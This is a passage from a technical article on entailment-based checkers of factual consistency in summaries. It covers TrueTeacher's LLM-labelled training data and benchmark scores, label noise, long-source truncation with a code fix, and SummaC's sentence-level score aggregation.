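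They also tried adding two solved examples to the prompt and asking the model to reason step by step. On 1,431 of FactCC's human-labelled sentences, accuracy was 93.6% with the plain prompt, 93.2% with solved examples and 93.8% with reasoning, so they kept the plain one.

| Summariser | Labelled consistent | Labelled inconsistent | Share inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 88,129 | 190,012 | 68% |
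| T5-base | 161,177 | 118,480 | 42% |
| T5-large | 195,681 | 81,986 | 30% |
| T5-3B | 229,097 | 45,662 | 17% |
| T5-11B | 233,815 | 39,423 | 14% |
| Total | 907,899 | 475,563 | 34% |

The weakest summariser produced 40% of the inconsistent examples and the strongest only 8%. A classifier could therefore get some of the labels right by recognising the style of a weak summariser, without comparing the summary with the article. Gekhman and colleagues did not test for this shortcut.

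TrueTeacher fine-tuned its student model, T5-11B, on all 475,563 inconsistent examples, an equal number of random consistent ones, and ANLI. It cut articles to fit 512 tokens during training. It saved the model every 1,000 steps and kept the version with the best ROC AUC on the 1,431 FactCC sentences, so human labels played a small part.

### Results on *TRUE*

In 2023, TrueTeacher's student model set a new record on the five summarisation datasets in *TRUE*. The table gives ROC AUC. WeCheck, the previous best single model, was trained on the combined scores of other checkers.

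| Checker | BBC (MNBM) | QAGS, BBC | FRANK | SummEval | QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B trained on ANLI | 77.9 | 83.8 | 89.4 | 80.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| WeCheck | 83.0 | 81.4 | 88.1 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| FLAN-PaLM 540B (the teacher) | 76.0 | 88.1 | 91.4 | 83.7 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| T5-11B trained on ANLI and TrueTeacher data | 78.1 | 89.4 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 89.4 | 87.8 |

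The ANLI model's scores for FRANK and QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail) come from *TRUE*, and the table in *TrueTeacher* swaps them by mistake. The swap doesn't change the average, but it makes it look as if the new data raised the FRANK score by 11.5 points and did not improve the QAGS score. The real gains were 4.2 points on FRANK and 7.3 on QAGS.

With the scores in the right places, the gains vary with the source of the articles. They are largest on SummEval (8.0) and QAGS (7.3), which use CNN/Daily Mail articles like those in the training data. The gains on the two BBC datasets are 5.6 and 0.2. The smaller gain is on Maynez and colleagues' summaries, where most errors are unsupported additions and WeCheck did much better.

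### Does the checker work on another outlet's articles?

Gekhman and colleagues tested this by giving each method 100,000 examples, half of them consistent, all based on CNN/Daily Mail articles. They trained T5-11B on each set and split the test data by article source. Their own ANLI baseline averaged 82.0, below the published 82.7.

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail articles | BBC articles | All five datasets |
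|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| ANLI and FactEdit | 83.0 | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| ANLI and DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| ANLI and FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| ANLI and Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| ANLI and TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.2 |

Falsesum matched TrueTeacher on CNN/Daily Mail articles, but it lowered the score on BBC articles by almost ten points. Anyone who had tested it only on CNN/Daily Mail would have recommended it. TrueTeacher was the only method to beat the ANLI baseline on BBC articles. (The published table gives its overall gain as 6.4 points, but 86.4 − 82.0 is 4.4.)

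The gain on BBC articles is only one point and isn't consistent across datasets. The score rose from 73.9 to 76.3 on Maynez and colleagues' summaries and from 93.2 to 93.9 on the BBC part of FRANK, but fell from 88.0 to 87.8 on the 239 BBC summaries in QAGS. This is good evidence that TrueTeacher data does no harm on a new outlet, but weak evidence that it helps a model as large as T5-11B. It helped the much smaller T5-base more, raising its BBC score from 78.3 to 82.3. DocNLI data also raised the T5-base score, to 78.9.

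The test also favours TrueTeacher because its student already knew the style of the summaries, though the BBC articles were new to it. The five summarisers had been trained on XSum's BBC summaries. DocNLI, FactEdit and Falsesum alter human-written CNN/Daily Mail summaries, so for models trained on their data, both the style and the articles were new. Gekhman and colleagues attribute TrueTeacher's robustness to its use of machine-written summaries, but the match in style may explain part of it.

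The T5-base results may matter most to a developer with limited hardware. T5-base trained on ANLI and 100,000 TrueTeacher examples averaged 81.9 on the five datasets, about the same as T5-11B trained on ANLI alone.

### Better summaries or better labels?

TrueTeacher differs from Falsesum in both its summaries and its labels. To separate the effects of these differences, Gekhman and colleagues had FLAN-PaLM relabel Falsesum's altered summaries. They also randomly flipped labels in a copy of their own data to lower the label accuracy from 89% to 83.5%, the figure they derived for Falsesum from its human evaluation. Every training set in the table also includes ANLI, and the scores are averages over the five datasets.

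| Summaries | Labels | T5-11B | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered human-written | Falsesum's own | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Altered human-written | FLAN-PaLM | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Machine-written | FLAN-PaLM, some flipped | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| Machine-written | FLAN-PaLM | 86.4 | 81.9 |

Either change alone gives most of the improvement. Relabelling by itself raised T5-11B's score by 4.5 points, compared with 5.6 for both changes together, so a team that already has altered summaries could get much of the benefit by relabelling them.

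Randomly flipped labels imitate Falsesum's errors imperfectly. When Falsesum fails to introduce an error into a summary, it labels a consistent text inconsistent, and this probably happens more often with some kinds of edit than with others. A classifier can learn that pattern, which random flips lack. The test may therefore understate the harm done by Falsesum's bad labels and overstate the value of machine-written summaries.

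Machine-written summaries copy less from the article. Gekhman and colleagues combined the share of copied words and the length of the copied passages into one score, where lower means less copying. TrueTeacher scored 2.15, FactEdit 2.67, Falsesum 2.76, FactCC 7.93 and DocNLI 15.20. Training on summaries that copy less should help a checker judge modern summaries, which mostly rephrase their sources.

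### Errors in the labels

Ten researchers with experience of consistency checking reviewed 50 "consistent" and 50 "inconsistent" labels. They found mistakes in 10 of the "consistent" labels and 1 of the "inconsistent" ones. FLAN-PaLM was right 89% of the time (95% Wilson interval 81% to 94%), and nearly all its mistakes were failures to detect an inconsistency. If the 20% error rate among "consistent" labels holds for the whole training set, about 95,000 of the 475,563 examples labelled consistent are really inconsistent.

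Gekhman and colleagues tried to remove these by prompting FLAN-PaLM to confirm or reject each "consistent" label it had given. They dropped the rejected examples, which were 15% of the dataset. Judging by the discarded examples, this raised label accuracy by about five percentage points, but the student did not improve. With 100,000 examples, its average was 86.4 before filtering and 86 after.

They attribute this to the labels already being good and the student being able to tolerate some noise. Filtering may also have removed correctly labelled but difficult summaries, which are useful for training. Label errors still matter, since the random flips in the previous experiment lowered T5-11B's score by 0.9 points and T5-base's by 2.8. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that label noise hurts detection. It used noise that depends on the individual example,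 which is probably closer to a real labeller's mistakes than random flips are.

### Other languages

FactEdit and Falsesum rely on software that picks out who did what in a sentence, and such software exists for few languages. TrueTeacher needs only a summariser and a language model that can read the language. Gekhman and colleagues generated summaries of English, French, Spanish and German articles from WikiLingua, a multilingual summarisation dataset. They added 25,000 labelled examples in each language to the NLI training data of mT5-XXL, a multilingual version of T5.

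Average ROC AUC on human-labelled summaries in 45 languages rose from 71.6 to 75.3, and scores improved in 35 of the languages. Training on the same number of examples in English alone raised the average to 73.8 and improved scores in 32 languages. Some of the largest gains were in languages with no new training data, such as Hindi (72.2 to 86.5) and Igbo (62.2 to 75.7). Russian fell from 88.8 to 81.2, and English barely changed (80.2 to 80.0). Each language has only 70 test summaries, so the averages are much more reliable than the result for any one language.

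### How a student can beat its teacher

Gekhman and colleagues give two reasons why a student model trained on FLAN-PaLM's answers beat FLAN-PaLM, which is about 50 times larger. The student learned only one task, whereas FLAN-PaLM learned many, and the student was trained on the kind of articles and summaries that appear in the tests.

Averaging out the teacher's mistakes could also help. In the sample the researchers reviewed, FLAN-PaLM accepted 40 of 41 consistent summaries (98%) and rejected 49 of 59 inconsistent ones (83%). If its mistakes are random, a student trained on thousands of similar summaries can't predict which 17% of the inconsistent ones the teacher will accept, so it learns to score them all at about 0.17 and the consistent ones at about 0.98. Every consistent summary then ranks above every inconsistent one, which gives the student an AUC of 100, compared with about 90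 for the teacher's labels.

Real labelling mistakes are only partly random. If FLAN-PaLM regularly accepted summaries that credit a quotation to the wrong person, a student model trained on its labels would learn to accept them too.

With 100,000 TrueTeacher examples and no ANLI, the student averaged a ROC AUC of 85.2, about level with the 84.9 of its teacher, FLAN-PaLM. Adding ANLI raised the average to 86.4, and using the full TrueTeacher dataset raised it to 87.8. Most of the student's lead therefore came from ANLI's human-written examples and from nearly ten times as many teacher labels. The higher ROC AUC means that the student ranks summaries better than the teacher, but not necessarily that it gives more correct yes-or-no verdicts.

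### Is it still an NLI baseline?

The TrueTeacher checkpoint was trained on labelled summaries, so it isn't an off-the-shelf NLI classifier, even though Google tags it "natural-language-inference" on its model card and later papers call it an NLI system. It makes no difference that a language model supplied the labels.

A paper that uses the checkpoint should therefore list it among trained checkers. T5-11B trained only on ANLI is a natural baseline because it has the same architecture and size, so the difference between the two shows what the extra data adds. A comparison with a small RoBERTa model would mix the effect of the data with that of model size.

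The OECD also lists TrueTeacher in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The entry describes generating summaries and labelling them with a language model as part of evaluation, but those steps only produce the training data. Checking a summary requires only the summary, its source and the trained T5 model.

Google recommends the checkpoint for research on English summaries. The multilingual results come from separate models, so they don't show that this one works in other languages. The non-commercial licence also covers the training data, so a company can't avoid the restriction by training its own model on the same examples.

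### How it has done since 2025

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested the checkpoint on newer summaries. The table shows balanced accuracy when each checker judged whole summaries. HHEM is a small checker from Vectara, where several of the researchers work. Its training data included part of RAGTruth.

| Checker | Parameters | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
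|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher | 11B | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 62.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110M | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |

TrueTeacher did well only on AggreFact, whose summaries come from fine-tuned T5 models and others of that generation. The RAGTruth summaries come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and TofuEval uses meeting summaries written by GPT-3.5 and similar models. The BBC test in 2023 had changed the articles but kept a familiar style of summary. On RAGTruth and TofuEval, the checkpoint was not much better than chance, probably because it had learned from the mistakes of T5 models, though the unfamiliar sources, especially the meetings, may also have contributed.

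On TofuEval its macro-F1 was only 39.2, which suggests that it gave most summaries the same verdict. AlignScore-large, another checker in the comparison, has the same two scores on this dataset. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the TofuEval result deserves some caution.

The FaithBench scores are biased against TrueTeacher because FaithBench selected articles whose summaries had caused the most disagreement among a group of checkers that included TrueTeacher and HHEM. But this bias doesn't explain TrueTeacher's low average. Without FaithBench, TrueTeacher averages 65.5 and Bespoke-MiniCheck averages 79.4, a wider gap than with it included.

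Newer checkers now often serve as the baselines. *FaithLens* (2025) includes AlignScore, MiniCheck, FactCG and ClearCheck among its baselines, and *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) reports scores for HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck. TrueTeacher's checkpoint is still in use, for example in the 2026 study of legal citations, but that task is very different from checking the news summaries it was trained on.

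The TrueTeacher dataset may stay useful for longer than the original checkpoint. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on TrueTeacher data and ANLI. It averaged 85.3 on the five *TRUE* datasets, 2.5 points below the original TrueTeacher student and 2.6 points above an ANLI-trained T5-11B, which is 11 times its size.

They adapted this small model to check a summary while another model is still writing it. An ordinary entailment classifier is designed for complete sentences, so they needed examples of unfinished ones. They had GPT-4 mark the first unsupported phrase in each of TrueTeacher's inconsistent summaries. For example, GPT-4 marked "Pope of Argentina" in "Pope Francis has been sworn in as the new Pope of Argentina". Text that stops before the marked phrase counts as entailed, and text that includes the whole phrase counts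 as not entailed. They also added summaries in which GPT-4 had planted small errors.

During writing, the checker computes p_E for the summary so far plus each likely next token. If p_E is below 0.5, the program adjusts the token's raw score:

new score = old score + 5 × log(p_E / (1 − p_E))

A token with a p_E of 0.2 becomes 4⁵, or 1,024, times less likely relative to tokens the program does not adjust. For a one-billion-parameter Llama summariser, this raised the average share of supported sentences from 66.7% to 74.8% on BBC articles and from 71.7% to 79.2% on CNN/Daily Mail. Bespoke-MiniCheck classified the sentences, so the measured gain depends on how reliable that checker is, but ratings by GPT-4.1 also rose. The released training data for unfinished sentences has the same non-commercial licence as TrueTeacher's data.

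Other researchers have used the same approach with different models. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) collected summaries from four newer language models and had GPT-4o mark the unsupported phrases. Like Gekhman and colleagues, it argues that artificial errors don't capture the mistakes real models make.

*TrueBrief* (2026) still uses deliberate errors, injecting them into correct summaries to train a summariser to avoid them. With a small Qwen model, the faithfulness score was 0.73 with no injected errors and 0.71 when all the injected errors were distortions of the source. The score rose to 0.77 when the training data also included one of two kinds of invented detail, but was only 0.74 with both kinds.

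## Why long sources cause errors

The longest sources in most of the tests so far were news articles of a few hundred words. Annual reports, court judgments and book chapters are many times longer, and entailment classifiers make more mistakes on them for three reasons. The source may not fit into the model's input, the classifier may have learned only from short premises, and the evidence for a claim may lie in passages that are far apart. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to know which one caused a bad score.

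### When the source doesn't fit

Programs usually truncate an input that exceeds the model's limit, which means they cut off the excess. If a company report has 6,000 tokens, its summary has 60 and the limit is 2,048, only 1,988 tokens of the report fit, so about two thirds of it never reaches the classifier. With the 512-token limit of many encoders, more than nine tenths would be missing.

Suppose a summary mentions a factory closure that the report covers only near the end, after the part the classifier receives. That part neither supports nor contradicts the closure, so neutral is the right label, and the checker marks a correct summary as inconsistent. A better classifier given the same text would lead to the same error. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help either, because an invented closure would get about the same score as the real one.

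Truncation therefore mainly raises the false positive rate. If the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in the report, the evidence for a summary with one claim has about a 33% chance of remaining after truncation. For a summary with three claims from unrelated parts of the report, the chance that all the evidence remains is about 4%. Truncation does less harm to news stories, which usually put the main facts first, than to reports with their conclusions at the end. It can also hide an error, for example when a summary repeats an early figure and the report's later correction is cut off.

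### Cutting the source instead of the summary

Google's sample code for the TrueTeacher checkpoint can also cut off the summary. It joins the premise and hypothesis into one string, with the hypothesis last, and truncates the string to 2,048 tokens. By default, the widely used tokenizer library whose source code is in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* cuts from the right, which removes the end of the string first. With the 6,000-token report, the model would receive the first third of the report and none of the summary.

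Every summary of that report would then get the same score, because the inputs would be identical. This is easy to notice when a dataset has several summaries per source, but not when it has only one. A slightly shorter source can cause a subtler error by cutting off only the end of the summary. If the string is 30 tokens too long, the summary loses its last 30 tokens, which may include a mistake in the final sentence. Ordinary news articles fit well within the 2,048-token limit, so the sample code works well on the data it was written for.

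The remedy is to reserve space for the hypothesis and shorten only the premise:

```python
tail = tokenizer(f'hypothesis: {hypothesis}').input_ids
head = tokenizer(f'premise: {premise}', add_special_tokens=False,
                 truncation=True, max_length=2048 - len(tail)).input_ids
input_ids = torch.tensor([head + tail])
```

For inputs that fit, this should give the same tokens as the original code, which makes it easy to test. Tokenizers can also differ in which side they cut from by default, so it is safer to set `truncation_side` to `'right'` explicitly.

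Encoders take the two texts as a pair, so the fix is simpler. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*, `truncation=True` removes tokens from whichever text is longer, while `truncation='only_first'` shortens only the first text, here the premise. With `truncation=True`, short summaries stay whole but long ones can be cut. For a 900-token article, a 300-token summary and a limit of 512, it cuts both texts to about 256 tokens, so the summary loses about 44 tokens from its end. With `'only_first'`, the summary stays whole and the article keeps about 212 tokens.

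Both remedies keep the summary intact, but the end of the source is still missing. Anyone reporting results should therefore count tokens before truncation and state what share of the sources exceeded the limit.

### How short most premises are

Classifiers also make mistakes on long sources that fit within their input limit, perhaps partly because they were trained on short premises. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Question Answering and Text Summarization* (Mishra, Patel and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average premise has 14 words in SNLI, 22 in MNLI and 54 in ANLI. The news articles that Kryściński and colleagues used to test FactCC average 546 words.

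The same gap appears in the test sets in *TRUE*. The table gives source lengths in tokens, counted before a model's tokenizer splits words into pieces, so the lengths are close to word counts.

| Dataset | Task | Median source | Longest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | Dialogue | 21 | 71 |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 21 | 37 |
| DialFact | Dialogue | 22 | 174 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 23 | 64 |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 26 | 265 |
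| FEVER | Fact verification | 44 | 286 |
| MNBM | Summarisation | 287 | 10,315 |
| QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | Summarisation | 325 | 360 |
| QAGS, BBC | Summarisation | 339 | 520 |
| SummEval | Summarisation | 367 | 540 |
| FRANK | Summarisation | 550 | 1,005 |

To see how length affects accuracy, *TRUE* pooled all the datasets except VitaminC, sorted the texts into six groups by source length and sampled 1,000 from each. The ROC AUC of all three leading metrics fell once sources were longer than 200 tokens, even that of SummaC, which splits the source into sentences. But the T5-11B model trained on ANLI and the question-answering method Q² both stayed above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens, which *TRUE* describes as surprising.

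Truncation can't explain much of the ANLI model's decline, because the model accepted up to 2,048 tokens and only MNBM, the BBC collection, has sources much longer than 1,000.

In this analysis, the task changes along with source length. Above 286 tokens, every text is a summary. Between about 75 and 200 tokens, most of the texts are probably from FEVER, on which the ANLI model scores 93.2. Part of the drop after 200 tokens may therefore come from the switch from fact-checking claims to news summaries, which are harder to judge. The good result on the longest sources may also be specific to one dataset, since only FRANK has a median above 500 tokens, and the ANLI model does well on it (89.4). A fairer test would compare short and long sources within one dataset.

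### Training on longer premises

Mishra and colleagues tested the effect of training data more directly. They turned reading-comprehension exercises into NLI pairs, with the passage as the premise and the question and answer combined into a statement. For example, a question about which building four captives were in on Tuesday and the answer "CNN headquarters" become "The four captives were inside CNN headquarters on Tuesday." A wrong answer gives a statement that the passage doesn't entail. A language model wrote most of the statements. When its output was much longer or shorter than the question and answer together, they used a statement generated by simple rules instead.

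They then trained the same RoBERTa architecture on different datasets and tested the resulting models on whole news articles. One test used the 503 summary sentences from the FactCC study. The other used Falke and colleagues' articles, each with several candidate summaries, and counted how often the top-ranked summary was correct. The table also includes datasets from an earlier version of the paper, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020), *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*.

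| Training data | Average premise (words) | Balanced accuracy on summary sentences | Correct summary ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 22 | 51.9% | 49.5% |
| ANLI | 54 | 62.6% | 54.2% |
| CosmosQA | 75 | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| DREAM | 110 | 75.7% | 68.2% |
| MultiRC | 252 | 82.0% | 67.2% |
| RACE | 271 | 86.6% | 75.7% |

The classifiers trained on the three datasets with the longest premises did best on both tests. The amount of training data doesn't explain this, because MNLI is far larger than DREAM. Truncation doesn't explain it either. RoBERTa can take only 512 tokens, so the classifiers trained on MNLI and RACE both lost the ends of many articles, yet their balanced accuracy differs by almost 35 points.

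The MNLI classifier also did well when the premises were short. On Falke and colleagues' pairs of single sentences, it scored the correct one higher 81.8% of the time, but with whole articles it ranked summaries no better than chance. Scoring short segments of the article separately and taking the best score raised its balanced accuracy from 51.9% to 69.9%. This helps explain why the MNLI baseline in the FactCC study scored only 51.5%. Kryściński and colleagues had deleted the neutral pairs from that baseline's training data, but the long articles were probably the bigger problem, because Mishra and colleagues merged the neutral pairs with the contradictions instead and got almost the same result.

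The advantage of RACE is less clear in the ranking test. Mishra and colleagues' model put a correct summary first in 75.7% of cases, which they compared with 60.7% for ESIM, an older classifier from Falke and colleagues' study. But the best classifier in that study, BERT-base trained on MNLI, reached 72.0% with the article split into sentences. The test has 107 articles, so the lead over BERT-base is four articles.

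RACE and MNLI also differ in more than premise length. RACE consists of exam questions with several answers about the same passage, so a classifier trained on it has to distinguish many similar claims. Mishra and colleagues ruled out two other explanations, shared vocabulary and the automatic rewriting of questions. They didn't try the most direct test, which would be to cut the RACE passages down to the relevant sentences and retrain.

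DocNLI (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021), one of the altered-text datasets in the TrueTeacher comparison, also has long premises. Many of its 942,314 training pairs match a news article with a real or damaged summary.

A classifier could initially guess some of the labels from the summary alone, because damaged summaries read differently from real ones. Yin and colleagues countered this by adding pairs in which the premise is a damaged summary. The hypothesis is either the same damaged summary with one sentence removed, which is labeled entailed, or the original summary, which is labeled not entailed. After this change, a classifier given only the hypothesis reached an F1 score of 22.0, barely above the 19.9 of random guessing. But the added premises are summaries, so most premises in this document-level dataset are under 150 words.

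Training on DocNLI still helped with longer texts. On 600 multiple-choice questions about children's stories, RoBERTa-large chose the right answer 85.8% of the time after training on DocNLI, against 78.7% with ANLI and 70.7% with MNLI. On FEVER, where the premises are shorter, the three scores were within about two points. The benefit for checking summaries is doubtful, since adding DocNLI to ANLI made T5-11B slightly worse in the TrueTeacher experiments. Training on long premises may not help much if the errors in the training data differ from those that real summarisers make.

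### Evidence in distant passages

A long source can also cause errors when no single passage supports the claim. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a story in which a father and son go fishing and catch nothing. They help a man pull his truck out of the mud, and he gives them some fish, which they pass off as their own catch. At the end, the mother asks how they managed to clean and freeze the fish before getting home.

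A summary might say that the two pretended to have caught the fish but the mother saw through it. To confirm this, a reader has to combine the stranger's gift, the agreement to lie and the mother's question, and work out whom "they" and "this fellow" refer to. Each source sentence on its own is neutral towards the summary.

Classifiers trained on MNLI and SNLI get little practice combining information from several sentences, because the premises in those datasets are usually single sentences. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) introduced a dataset that requires combining several independent sentences, and found that a majority vote over the sentences doesn't solve it. Splitting a long source, as SummaC and *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) do, avoids truncation and keeps the premises short. But it can make combining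 information harder if the necessary sentences end up in different pieces.

### Do longer input windows solve the problem?

ModernBERT, a newer encoder, accepts 8,192 tokens, enough for the whole 6,000-token report and its summary. This removes the truncation, but the premise is still longer than most of the texts used to train the model. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports that the model's general training used 1.7 trillion tokens with a window of 1,024 before further training extended the window to about 8,000. Developers then have to train it on NLI data, where most of the available premises are also short. The TrueTeacher checkpoint has a similar gap, since its training cut articles to fit 512 tokens, while its model card recommends a limit of 2,048.

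tasksource's *ModernBERT-base-nli* included DocNLI in its training and reports an accuracy of 0.77 on it. That is less impressive than it looks. Only 12% of the pairs in DocNLI's own test set are entailed, so if the figure comes from that set, always answering "not entailed" would score 0.88. The model card also lists two results for ContractNLI, a dataset of legal contracts: 0.87 for a version called "seg" and 0.79 for one called "full". It doesn't explain the names. If they mean selected passages and complete contracts, the classifier loses eight points when it has to find the evidence itself.

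Other research gives only indirect evidence. *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025), which checks claims against retrieved passages, predicts that ModernBERT would improve its results but leaves the test to future work. *LettuceDetect* (2025) uses ModernBERT to find unsupported content in answers based on retrieved documents, but it trains the model for that task, so its results don't show how an off-the-shelf classifier would do. Some documents also exceed ModernBERT's 8,192-token limit. *EpiLens* (2026) compares its retrieval-based system for epidemiology papers with a ModernBERT baseline that splits the longest papers into several windows and averages their encodings.

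An older comparison shows that a longer input window can matter less than the model itself. Yin and colleagues trained Longformer-base, which accepts up to 4,096 tokens, on DocNLI with a limit of about 1,300 tokens. Its F1 score was 44.4, against 61.2 for RoBERTa-large with 512 tokens. Longformer did improve when it received more of the text, but Longformer-base is a smaller model than RoBERTa-large, and Yin and colleagues didn't have the computing power to tune it properly.

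The more recent *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) has the hardest test, which uses book chapters averaging 5,101 tokens and expert-written summaries averaging 505. In about half of the summaries, GPT-4o either added an invented sentence or rewrote a sentence to contradict the original. Longformer and another long-input encoder, HAT, were close to chance even after training on this data. Longformer flagged 87% of the altered summaries, but only 48% of the summaries it flagged had been altered. AlignScore, a consistency checker that was not trained further on this data, did little better.

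Liu and colleagues' own model divides the chapter and the summary into chunks, encodes each chunk separately and learns which ones to combine to reach a verdict. They report a balanced accuracy of 67.2%, against 57.4% for GPT-4o-mini. But the 67.2% is inconsistent with the model's precision (54.5%) and recall (73.2%), which imply about 58% if 48% of the summaries were altered, and less if the share was higher, so the model's real lead may be about one point.

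These results may also understate what long-window encoders can do, because the summaries are long too. Finding one bad sentence among 500 tokens is hard whatever the length of the source. Liu and colleagues assumed that the original summaries were faithful and checked only the fluency of the altered ones, so some labels may be wrong. The scores are averages over all chapters, so they don't show how accuracy changes with the length of the source or the position of the evidence.

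### Finding the cause of a bad score

A developer can test for these effects with a few dozen claims, each clearly supported by a short passage. The developer places each passage at the beginning, middle or end of a longer text made of unrelated paragraphs, and increases the total length in steps from about 200 tokens to beyond the model's limit. A sudden fall in p_E when the passage crosses the limit points to truncation. If p_E falls gradually while the whole text still fits within the limit, the classifier has trouble with long premises. Comparing positions at the same length shows whether it overlooks evidence in some parts of the source.

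To test whether the distance between pieces of evidence causes errors, the developer needs claims that depend on two sentences. The developer places these sentences next to each other in the long text, then far apart, and changes nothing else. If the entailment probability p_E drops only when they are far apart, a longer window won't help, because the classifier already has both sentences.

Unrelated filler makes these tests easier than checking claims against real documents. A company report, for example, may describe several factory closures, and the classifier has to match the claim to the right one. Good results with filler are therefore weaker evidence than bad ones. Filler from the same kind of document makes the test more realistic, as long as it doesn't support or contradict the claim.

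## Splitting the source and the checked text and combining the scores

Splitting a long source and its summary into sentences and scoring every source-summary pair produces dozens or hundreds of entailment probabilities instead of one. The rule that combines them, called the aggregation, can determine whether the summary passes.

### How SummaC works

The best-known method of this kind is SummaC, which Laban and colleagues published in 2022. Its zero-shot version has four steps:

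1. Split the source into M sentences and the summary into N sentences.
2. Run an entailment classifier on all M × N pairs, with the source sentence as premise, and record each p_E.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest p_E from any source sentence.
4. Average the N values that remain.

Falke and colleagues used the same formula to rerank summaries in 2019, but with a much weaker classifier. In one of Laban and colleagues' examples, a classifier that received the whole document gave a three-sentence summary a p_E of 0.91, although nothing in the document supports the last sentence. Scored separately, the three sentences got maxima of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their average is 0.67, and an editor can see from the 0.04 which sentence to check.

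A maximum depends on a single number, so one classifier mistake can determine the score of a sentence. The other version, SummaC-Conv, uses all M probabilities. It sorts them into 50 bins of equal width, counts how many fall into each bin, and turns the counts into one score with a small set of learned weights. With five bins, for example, the probabilities 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 become the counts 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 of FactCC's artificially altered examples. The classifier stays unchanged, but the aggregation is trained on labelled summaries, so the zero-shot version is the proper off-the-shelf baseline.

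Both versions were tested on six collections of human-labelled news summaries, with a threshold tuned separately for each collection. The table gives the average balanced accuracy and the speed on one graphics card.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4% | 433 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 72.1% | 435 |
| QuestEval (questions and answers) | 69.4% | 23 |
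| DAE (grammatical relations) | 64.2% | 755 |
| FactCC | 62.8% | 13,900 |
| MNLI classifier, whole article | 61.3% | 6,200 |

Conv's score of 74.4% was a record in 2022, and many researchers changed their minds about entailment classifiers because of it. Part of Conv's lead over the zero-shot version comes from the FactCC test set, which resembles Conv's training data. Without that set, the lead falls from 2.4 points to 1.7. On Falke and colleagues' summaries, the zero-shot version scored 70.4% and Conv scored 64.7%.

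### Did the splitting help?

Laban and colleagues concluded that entailment classifiers work best on sentence-level input, but their results support this for only one of the two classifiers. The table shows the zero-shot method's balanced accuracy with different units of text.

| Source split into | Summary split into | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | 56.4% | 72.1% |
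| Not split | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentences | Not split | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting both the article and the summary added 14 points for the MNLI classifier but nothing for the classifier also trained on VitaminC. The best zero-shot result came from splitting only the summary and leaving the article whole. VitaminC's premises are short too, so training on them did not teach the classifier to handle long premises. The T5-11B model in *TRUE* also took the whole source as input, and it did about as well as SummaC in that paper.

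Splitting the source helps when a classifier handles whole articles badly or when the text is too long for the classifier's input. A developer whose sources do fit should try both with and without splitting. Checking a whole summary against single source sentences works badly with either classifier, because one sentence of an article rarely supports everything in a summary.

### Mean or minimum

Suppose a company report contains three sentences and a summary of it contains two. The scores are invented.

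| Source sentence | "The company shut its Leeds factory." | "More closures will follow next year." |
|---|---|---|
| The company closed its Leeds plant in March. | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| A second plant is moving to shorter shifts. | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The board is reviewing its other sites. | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the summary passes using the mean of the two maxima (0.625) but fails using their minimum (0.30). The minimum gives the right answer under the strict definition of consistency, since the report doesn't say that more closures will follow.

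A single low score affects the mean less as summaries get longer. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.30, the mean is 0.885, which hardly any threshold would reject. Using the minimum instead makes longer summaries more likely to be wrongly rejected. If the classifier wrongly gives a low score to 5% of supported sentences, and these mistakes are independent, a fully supported ten-sentence summary has a 40% chance of failing (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

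On the six SummaC datasets, Laban and colleagues got 72.1% with the mean of the summary sentences' scores, 69.1% with the maximum, and 68.8% with the minimum. The maximum can give a summary a high score for one good sentence, however many others are invented. Since that rule still beat the minimum, the benchmark is a poor basis for choosing between rules. Most of its summaries have three sentences or fewer, and all three rules give the same score for the one-sentence BBC summaries.

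### What gets lost between sentences

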